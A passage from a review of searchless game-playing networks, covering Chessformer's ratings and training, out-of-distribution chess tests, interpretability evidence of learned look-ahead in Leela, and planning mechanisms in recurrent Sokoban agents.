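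| Chessformer, value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues' 270M transformer | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

Chessformer's policy beats the older transformer with 56 times less computation. Most of the difference in computation arises because the older transformer evaluates every legal move, while Chessformer's policy needs only one evaluation. Monroe and colleagues assume 20 legal moves per position, so the older transformer's 427 billion operations cover 20 evaluations of about 21 billion each. One Chessformer evaluation takes just over a third as many operations. When Chessformer also evaluates every legal move, it gains 92 points but uses 20 times as much computation.

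The 75-point lead of Chessformer's policy is less certain than the reduction in computation. Both tournaments set the older transformer's rating at 2299, but ratings can shift with the other players in the pool. Monroe and Chalmers quote a rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy from the earlier version of the DeepMind paper, while the revised version lists 1777 with the same reference point.

The convolutional Leela network also rates far below T82, the Leela network in DeepMind's tournament. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional too, but Miłosz and colleagues say that a T82 network with the same width and depth is a transformer. If they mean the same network, the difference in design could explain much of the gap.

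Chessformer also made Leela stronger with search. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the full engine's convolutional network with Chessformer, Leela gained over 100 rating points at each of three time controls. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. As in Go, better networks therefore need not narrow the gap between playing with and without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which use their own scale, had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on 19 April 2026.

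In some positions, a single evaluation is more accurate than a long search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress (a defence that the stronger side can't break through). Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still gave the other side an advantage of seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Without search, Monroe and Chalmers' network gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Searching further doesn't reveal a fortress if every line ends in another position that looks winning. But this is one hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often the network judges such positions correctly.

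### Mates at increasing depth

Researchers can use forced mates to test a network at a known depth. In a mate in N, the attacker mates on its Nth move, which is 2N − 1 plies ahead. Miłosz and colleagues gave the released Chessformer network 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and 4,465 positions with a mate in exactly five. They counted a position as solved only if the network's most probable move kept the forced mate at every step.

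| Mate in | Plies | Solved | Solved, divided by the figure one row up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | – |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The decline is partly due to longer mates offering more chances to go wrong, but their first moves are also harder to find. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If those remaining positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the last column shows roughly how often the network finds the first move, and this figure falls with depth from 98.9% to 75.2%. This could be because the network can calculate only so far, or because deep mates look less like familiar patterns.

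On a separate set of 100,000 puzzles, the network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and in 71% of those the correct move was its second choice. A modest search would soon try the correct move in most of these positions, which helps explain why it improves puzzle accuracy so much.

### Training a network for its own games

Chessformer learned to reproduce the output of a search, and Miłosz and colleagues identify two ways this differs from learning to play without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who won't search afterwards. The training positions also come from games played with search, while a weaker player without search reaches different positions. The researchers therefore continued Chessformer's training with self-play in which neither side searched.

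Each of the 2,000 training steps used one move from each of 1,024 parallel games, or about two million moves in all. The network's value output v estimates the expected score for the side to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a move a leads from position s to position s′, where the opponent is to move, its advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

Suppose the network gives White an expected score of 0.50 before a move and gives Black 0.42 after it. White's expected score is now 0.58, so the advantage is +0.08 and training makes the move more probable. A move with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

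This rule alone can narrow the policy too much. If the probability of a good move drops to almost zero, self-play stops trying it and the network can't learn that it was good. Without a safeguard, the policy put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four plies of the game. The original network needed about 22,000 different sequences to reach 95%. The researchers therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

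$$\text{policy loss} = -A(s,a)\log \pi(a\mid s) + \beta\sum_{b}\pi_0(b\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_0(b\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}$$

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original policy, b runs over the legal moves, and β, set to 0.01, controls the penalty's strength. If π₀ gives a move substantial probability and that move's probability under π approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit.

The highest-rated version gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The gain in strength is small, and some of it is probably luck, since it is the best result from many configurations. Training mainly corrected near misses. Neither of the two versions the researchers examined solved any of the 390 positions in which the original network had given the correct move a probability below 5%.

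Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of Chessformer directly on puzzle solutions, again for 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on puzzles it had never seen rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and from 60% to 68% on those rated 2400 or higher. But it lost 258 Elo points, and against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730.

The researchers blame the choice of training positions, which came from a fixed collection rather than the network's own games. Puzzles also always contain something to find, unlike ordinary positions, so a network trained only on puzzles might play for a brilliant combination where a quiet move is better, though this is a conjecture. Whatever the cause, puzzle scores are no substitute for results in full games, so the transformer's near tie with AlphaZero on puzzles is weak evidence that it had replaced AlphaZero's search.

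### Unfamiliar positions

Without search, which can start afresh from any legal position, a network depends on what it learned in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far that learning carries over to positions unlike those in training. They trained a new 270-million-parameter transformer by behavioural cloning on ChessBench, after removing the rare positions in which a player has an unusual set of pieces, such as three queens. They let it choose from all possible moves, legal or not.

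In ordinary test positions, every move the network chose was legal. In unusual kinds of position that the researchers had removed from training, at least 97% of its moves were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The rules it had learned carried over to positions unlike those in training much better than its judgement of good moves did.

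Whole games gave a similar result. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, the network dropped from third to fifth in a field of six, behind weakened versions of Stockfish that it had outranked in standard chess. On Lichess, however, its ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were nearly equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on remembered openings and patterns, so the shuffle hurts both sides. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position.

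The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. But it still beat weakened versions of a Stockfish program adapted for such variants in 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. This network has a standard rating of about 1550, far below the 2895 that another network earned, so a stronger network might do better. Ruoss and colleagues also describe a risk that resembles the attacks on KataGo. Their network plays almost deterministically, so an opponent who plays it many times might find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

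### Learning from the moves of a game

A different input avoids the blindness to repetition. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, trained a transformer on the sequence of moves in each game instead of on board positions. It therefore has the full history, but has to work out where the pieces stand before it can choose a good move. Li and Jiang express this as

$$P \le \min(T, Q)$$

where T is the network's ability to keep track of the board, Q is the quality of its decisions and P is its overall performance. Good decisions are no use if the network has lost track of a bishop.

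Tracking the board and choosing good moves need different training data. Games between weak players contain a wide variety of positions, which helps the network learn to track the board, while games between strong players contain better moves. Performance fell when Li and Jiang removed weaker players' games. Giving stronger players' games more weight while keeping the rest improved the network's decisions, and enlarging the network from 28 million to 120 million parameters improved tracking. Making both changes helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

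The final network earned a rating of 2570 over 253 games of bullet, the fastest common form of online chess. Li and Jiang wanted it to play like a strong human, mistakes included, so the rating isn't an estimate of the highest strength this approach can reach. The rating also comes from a different pool than the DeepMind network's blitz ratings, so these figures can't show which network is stronger.

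### Designs on the border of search

Some recent chess systems replace tree search with something smaller instead of removing search entirely. Miłosz and colleagues place two 2025 designs in this group. Hamara and colleagues train a network to arrange positions in an abstract space according to their value, and the system chooses moves by navigating that space. Ye and colleagues' DiffuSearch builds an implicit search into a diffusion model, which produces its output by refining a noisy draft over several passes.

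Such a system still searches if ordinary code compares several lines of play, even if those lines are only a few plies deep. DiffuSearch is a borderline case like TreeQN, because its designers built the repeated passes into the network. It can also use more computation per move than a network that evaluates the position once, so its results don't show what a single pass can do.

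## Leela Chess Zero: evidence of look-ahead inside the network

Results on mate puzzles do not show whether a network works out a line or recognises a familiar pattern. To find out, researchers have to examine the computation itself, and Leela's policy network suits this well. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token, as a language model does with words. For every square it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which it updates in each of its 15 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square on its own. The network then scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square.

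Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to examine.

### Selecting the puzzles

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela on puzzles where calculation was likely to matter. The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles with best lines of at least three plies. Leela, which has 109 million parameters, had to solve each puzzle, and a smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters had to fail. Specifically, Leela had to assign each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the smaller network had to assign each of them 10% or less. The smaller network also had to assign the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles met these criteria.

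The filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there.

In one of the puzzles, used as an example below, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving mate. The target squares of the first and third plies are g6 and h4.

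### Three experiments on one puzzle

Activation patching tests whether the network needs the information at a particular place. The researchers first make a slightly altered board, by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer works. They choose an alteration that changes Leela's output a lot and the small network's very little, since a crude rule of thumb should miss its importance. In the example, the alteration is on h6. They then run Leela on the original position but overwrite the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability p of the correct move drops, that square held something the network was using. They measure the drop in log odds:

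$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the early layers of the example, only h6 matters, because nothing else in the input differs. In the late layers, g6 matters most, because the score of the knight move depends on it directly. In the middle layers, h4 matters most, although no piece will land there for another two plies. Across all the puzzles, patching the third ply's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares lowers the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

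If the network uses a future move on h4 to choose a present move to g6, it must carry information between those squares. The researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of 4,096 weights between squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in this head's table connects the third ply's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

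Other heads appear to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. For each puzzle, they cut the information leaving the third ply's target square, but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. In the example, they would cut h4's links in the rook heads, except the one to d4, so the network could still represent the rook's move but not what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while the same cut in heads for other pieces had little effect. The test used only lines longer than three plies, so that the third move still had consequences to compute.

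The third experiment used a probe, a small model trained to read one particular fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's target square t₁, the probe estimates the probability that the third ply lands on square y:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here h is a square's activations, U, V and c are what the probe learns, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The form copies the way an attention head computes its weights. On puzzles kept out of the probe's training, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. (The paper quotes 92% for the whole move, but its graph shows the figure for the target square.)

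Together, the probing and patching results are good evidence that Leela represents the rook's move to h4 and relies on it when choosing the knight's move to g6. Both methods are needed because a probe can detect information that the network never uses, and patching can identify an important square without showing what information is stored there.

The evidence has limits, most of which Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. They followed only one line per position and identified parts of a mechanism, not a full algorithm. Their puzzles are unusually hard and forcing, so the results don't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The effects are also much weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 together. Patching the target square of the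 opponent's reply had no comparable effect in any group, which is odd for a mechanism that follows a line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to need much computation.

### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated these experiments on the same network with lines of five and seven plies. The fifth ply's target square had a measurable effect in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh ply's had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on this network than on a random one. The evidence for look-ahead at seven plies is therefore weak, and that depth looks like the limit of what these methods can detect.

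The size of the effect depended on where the moves landed. A future move mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the solver's previous move. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when it landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Cruz found this order at the third and fifth plies and, less clearly, at the seventh, which suggests the network reuses one mechanism at several depths. But Cruz acknowledges that L12H12 breaks the pattern in some groups of five-ply puzzles. Many groups are also small, since the cut-off for inclusion was 50 puzzles.

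To study alternative lines, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and the follow-ups to both were clear. Only about 600 of four million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the four groups analysed contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each. Patching the third ply's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines, which is probably right in the sense that it computes follow-ups for both moves. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so a patch that weakens the support for one move automatically makes the other more probable. The network may therefore compare the two lines only in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities.

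### Solutions that disappear before the output

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 sometimes connects the squares of a mating line even when Leela plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) studied such failures systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which shows the move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. The technique sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and feeds the earlier layer's activations into the normal output stage.

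They ran a tournament between the resulting policies, with the Leela policy from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament as a reference, its rating fixed at 2292. The table gives the ratings for some of the layers, numbered 0 to 14, along with the probability of the knight sacrifice from the example above.

| Output read after | Rating | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 9.8% |
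| Layer 0 | 609 | 0.5% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 1.4% |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 10.8% |
| Layer 9 | 1055 | 14.7% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 53.1% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 33.2% |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2268 | 70.7% |

Playing strength rises quickly over the first layers, barely changes through the middle layers and then climbs steeply, with the last layer alone adding almost 600 rating points. In the example, the top-ranked move is a queen check after layer 0 and a rook move attacking Black's queen from layer 4 to layer 8. The sacrifice ranks first from layer 9, close to the depth where patching h4 has its largest effect. The middle layers' low ratings may be misleading, because the output stage was trained on final activations and may decode earlier ones poorly.

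In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves. They also required the network to give every later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish each line after the correct first move. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles and ends in mate in 46%. In 68%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of cases, its value output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. An agent that used the value output to compare the positions after every legal move would therefore avoid many of these mistakes.

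Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier experiments to test whether the look-ahead mechanism had failed in these positions, with a middle layer picking the right move by luck. The third ply's target square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Patching and cutting connections also had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, partly because the network already gave the correct move a low probability, which left little room for a further drop.

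The experiments show that look-ahead was active, but not that it always produced the solution. The clearest test used forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the one weight in L12H12 knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other connections were enough to keep it first.

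Most of the damage happens very late. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the attention step of the last layer, and only the final feed-forward step removes it. To find out what changes, the researchers used the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. For a term c, the preference of layer ℓ in position s is

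$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where π is the policy read from that layer and s_m is the position after move m. A positive value for king safety means that the layer's policy favours moves that make the king safer. Early and middle layers favour attack, and later ones shift towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then tried to reverse the shift by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the network runs. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved before, raising accuracy from 88.6% to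 about 92%. Steering with random directions helped much less.

They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the solutions found by look-ahead. The steering result supports this, but less strongly than the 71.7% figure suggests. On the general set, steering also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which by their percentages is roughly 235 of the 519 new solutions. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to override, so the gain must come from something else, probably a general push towards aggressive moves, which tend to solve puzzles. The same push may also explain some of the recovered forgotten puzzles.

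Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the training target as the cause of forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to copy a search rather than to solve puzzles, so they ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle. The search put 93% of its visits on the correct move on average, so training would have rewarded the solution if the position had come up. Preferring safety presumably works better in the positions that do come up. A searchless agent plays the wrong move in these puzzles, while Leela with search recovers the solution after enough simulations, though this takes longer than it would with the policy read one layer earlier.

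### A missed mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a broader method to examine BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained replacements for its attention and feed-forward layers that reconstruct each layer's output from a small number of features. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as one of the player's own pawns. The researchers then changed features one at a time to find which ones affect a given move.

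In one position, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Three features carried the information that the bishop controls h7 from the d3 square to the h7 square. Another marked the squares covered by Black's rook on f7, which doesn't defend h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. When the researchers copied this marking to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

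The network therefore had parts of the answer, but something else outweighed them. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and switching off only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. They suggest that the network treats White's position as secure because the pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields the king. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the network were only moving a queen that had lost its protection, another capture by the queen should also have become more likely, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.6%.

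Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's two highest-ranked moves in many positions. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features in both sets combined. The overlap fell to 1.6% where the network clearly favoured one move. Changing a feature affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. It fits Cruz's results on alternative lines, and again the moves may interact only when the network turns their scores into probabilities.

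### Calculation or a stock of patterns

These measurements could also come from a network that has no general ability to look ahead and instead holds thousands of tactical patterns, each with its important squares marked. One pattern might be a knight sacrifice on g6 that opens the h-file for a rook. That pattern would include h4, so patching h4 would hurt performance, information would flow from h4 to g6, and a probe could read the rook's destination. Because the selected lines are nearly forced, the position on the board already determines the third ply. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

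This reading explains why the mechanism is so uneven. L12H12 matters most after a sacrifice and capture and when the line ends in mate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when there is no mate. In three-ply puzzles where all the moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. Lin and colleagues found features that look like stored tactics, including one in an early layer for squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one. It was active on only about 10% of such squares, as expected of a narrow pattern. Missing a mate in one is also hard to reconcile with a reliable look-ahead procedure, although the related Chessformer network almost never missed one.

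If the network had learned only a collection of unrelated patterns, there would be no reason to expect it to reuse the same parts. Head L12H12 carries information from a future target square to the present one across many different tactics, and at several depths. The heads that follow piece moves appear to work out the effects of a piece on a square it hasn't reached yet. Forgotten puzzles are consistent with both look-ahead and pattern recognition, since the preference for safety could outweigh either a calculated line or a recognised sacrifice.

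The evidence best fits a position between the two. Leela represents some future moves and uses them to choose the present one, which is learned look-ahead as defined at the start. It does so mainly in forcing lines of a few plies, using different components for different kinds of tactic. Many simpler patterns compete with look-ahead to determine the move. Nobody has shown that Leela searches through alternatives for the one that scores best, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires.

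Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike those in its training, or on chess with slightly changed rules. Unfamiliar positions under the normal rules would make the fairer test. If a piece moved in a new way, stored tactics involving it would fail, but so would the heads that follow piece moves, because they learned the old moves.

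## Sokoban: a recurrent network that forms plans

Leela's policy network chooses each move in a single pass and carries no computation over to the next. A recurrent network keeps its internal state between moves, so it can build up a plan over time. Researchers have studied this most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small maze until each is on a target square. None of them claims that the agents beat the best human players, but they have described the plans inside a searchless network in more detail than anyone has for chess.

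The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. A push can also block a corridor that the player needs later. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no fast general method for solving it is known. The levels in these studies have an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for each box it puts on a target, and a small penalty for every step.

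### The DRC agent

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested whether an agent could learn to plan without a model of the game or a built-in planning method. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), consists of layers with memory. Each layer stores a grid of numbers aligned with the board and updates every square from its neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. If f is one run through the layers (a "tick"), i the encoded board and s the network's state, then

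$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Each move therefore gets nine layer updates in sequence, and the final state is the starting point for the next move.

The DRC's training is model-free. It makes actions more probable when they bring more reward than the network predicted. Unlike the Go and chess networks above, the DRC is never trained on the output of a search.

| Agent | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
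|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep network without memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates 15 steps with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory not laid out as a board) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (built-in tree, related to TreeQN) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (built-in planning by value iteration) | 12% | 56% |

The three agents with built-in planning machinery did worse than the general-purpose convolutional networks. I2A's score of 84% may understate its ability, since its developers had earlier reported 90% under different training conditions. Even 90% is well below the DRC's score.

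These levels were fairly easy. Guez and colleagues also assembled a hard set from levels that a trained DRC(3,3) had failed ten times. A larger agent, DRC(9,1), solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by the small DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took 10 hours. Search could therefore solve many levels that a strong agent without search could not, but the 14-point difference doesn't measure what search would add to DRC(9,1), because the two systems used different networks.

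The researchers then gave trained agents more time by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, although the board had not changed. An LSTM without the board layout did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps seem to help by preventing pushes that look good at first but ruin the rest of the level.

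### Reading and changing the plan

A gain from extra time suggests planning but doesn't show what the network computes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either can also be "never". They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Giving them the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

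When the probes' output is drawn as arrows on the board, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the central target. The box would have cut the player off from the square needed for the next push, even though no wall blocked the route. Over the following ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked.

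To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activations along the short route, and an arrow pointing along the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions, same layers |
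|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The plan clearly influences behaviour, though the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 handmade designs. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, where changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, and excluded pushes that would obviously get the box stuck. Their probe also identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. In Leela, the evidence of look-ahead was already weak at seven plies, but Sokoban has no opponent whose replies could upset a long plan.

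### Why the agent paces

The DRC sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which may help by giving it more time to plan. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. A four-step loop gives DRC(3,3) 12 more ticks, or 36 layer updates. At a penalty of 0.1 points per step, the loop loses 0.4 points, while a single bad push can forfeit the 10 points for finishing the level.

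To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, which eliminated about 75% of its early loops. When they replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. These results are strong evidence that the agent paces to gain computing time, although some loops are probably accidental.

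The plan also improved faster during loops. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms, rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matched times outside loops. This is weaker evidence because plans scored only 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% elsewhere, so they had more room to improve.

### How the network stores and extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. The three layers of DRC(3,3) have 96 channels in total, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 20 channels, a strong value on a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier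 steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

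The network's weights show how a plan grows. The first layers mark possible pushes next to boxes and targets. Small patterns of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then copy a push to the next square. Some extend a route forwards and others backwards. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route normally turns only when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along a route, weakening it. When two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

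The level below is an invented example of this process. In it, @ is the player, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. Walls also surround the level.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    @  B  .  .  .
3    .  .  #  #  .
4    .  .  #  .  T
```

An arrow on a square means a box there will move in that direction. Suppose down starts slightly ahead of right on b2, as it did in a level Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, which had two equally good routes.

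| Stage | Forward from the box | Backward from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ↓ and → on b2, with ↓ stronger | ↓ on e3, → on d4 |
| 2 | ↓ on b3, weaker → on c2 | ↓ on e2; the route through d4 meets the wall on c4 |
| 3 | The downward route turns: → on b4, into the wall on c4 | The route through e2 turns: → on d2 |
| 4 | Negative values spread from c4 to b4, b3 and b2, and → wins on b2 | The routes join: → on b2, c2 and d2, then ↓ on e2 and e3 |

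The player pushes the box right three times, walks around through d1 to e1 and pushes it down twice. In the real network these stages overlap, because every layer updates the whole board at once.

In a real 20×20 level, a route growing back from the target ran into a dead end, and negative values from a wall weakened it until another route replaced it. When the researchers made the values at that wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, wherever a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in long-term channels, but only 49% in short-term channels, where negative values also serve other purposes. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

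### How close this comes to search

The DRC plays without explicit search, and its plans are a form of learned look-ahead. It is less clear whether the network searches internally. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They found no sign that it stores a value for each plan, and the levels on which it needed more thinking time were not those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

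By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues saw counterparts in the network to the main parts of a search algorithm. The extension kernels act as a partial model of the game because they encode where each push takes a box. The strength of a path channel acts somewhat like a value because it determines which of the competing routes prevails. They also made the stronger claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer.

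Another of their experiments makes that label doubtful. They started the network with two partly planned routes to a target, one of 13 squares and the other of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first or most strongly. It usually picks short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths. It still generates alternatives, discards impossible ones and settles on one, which is closer to search than anything researchers have found in Leela. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective represented inside the network, and this way of choosing between routes is a weak candidate for one.

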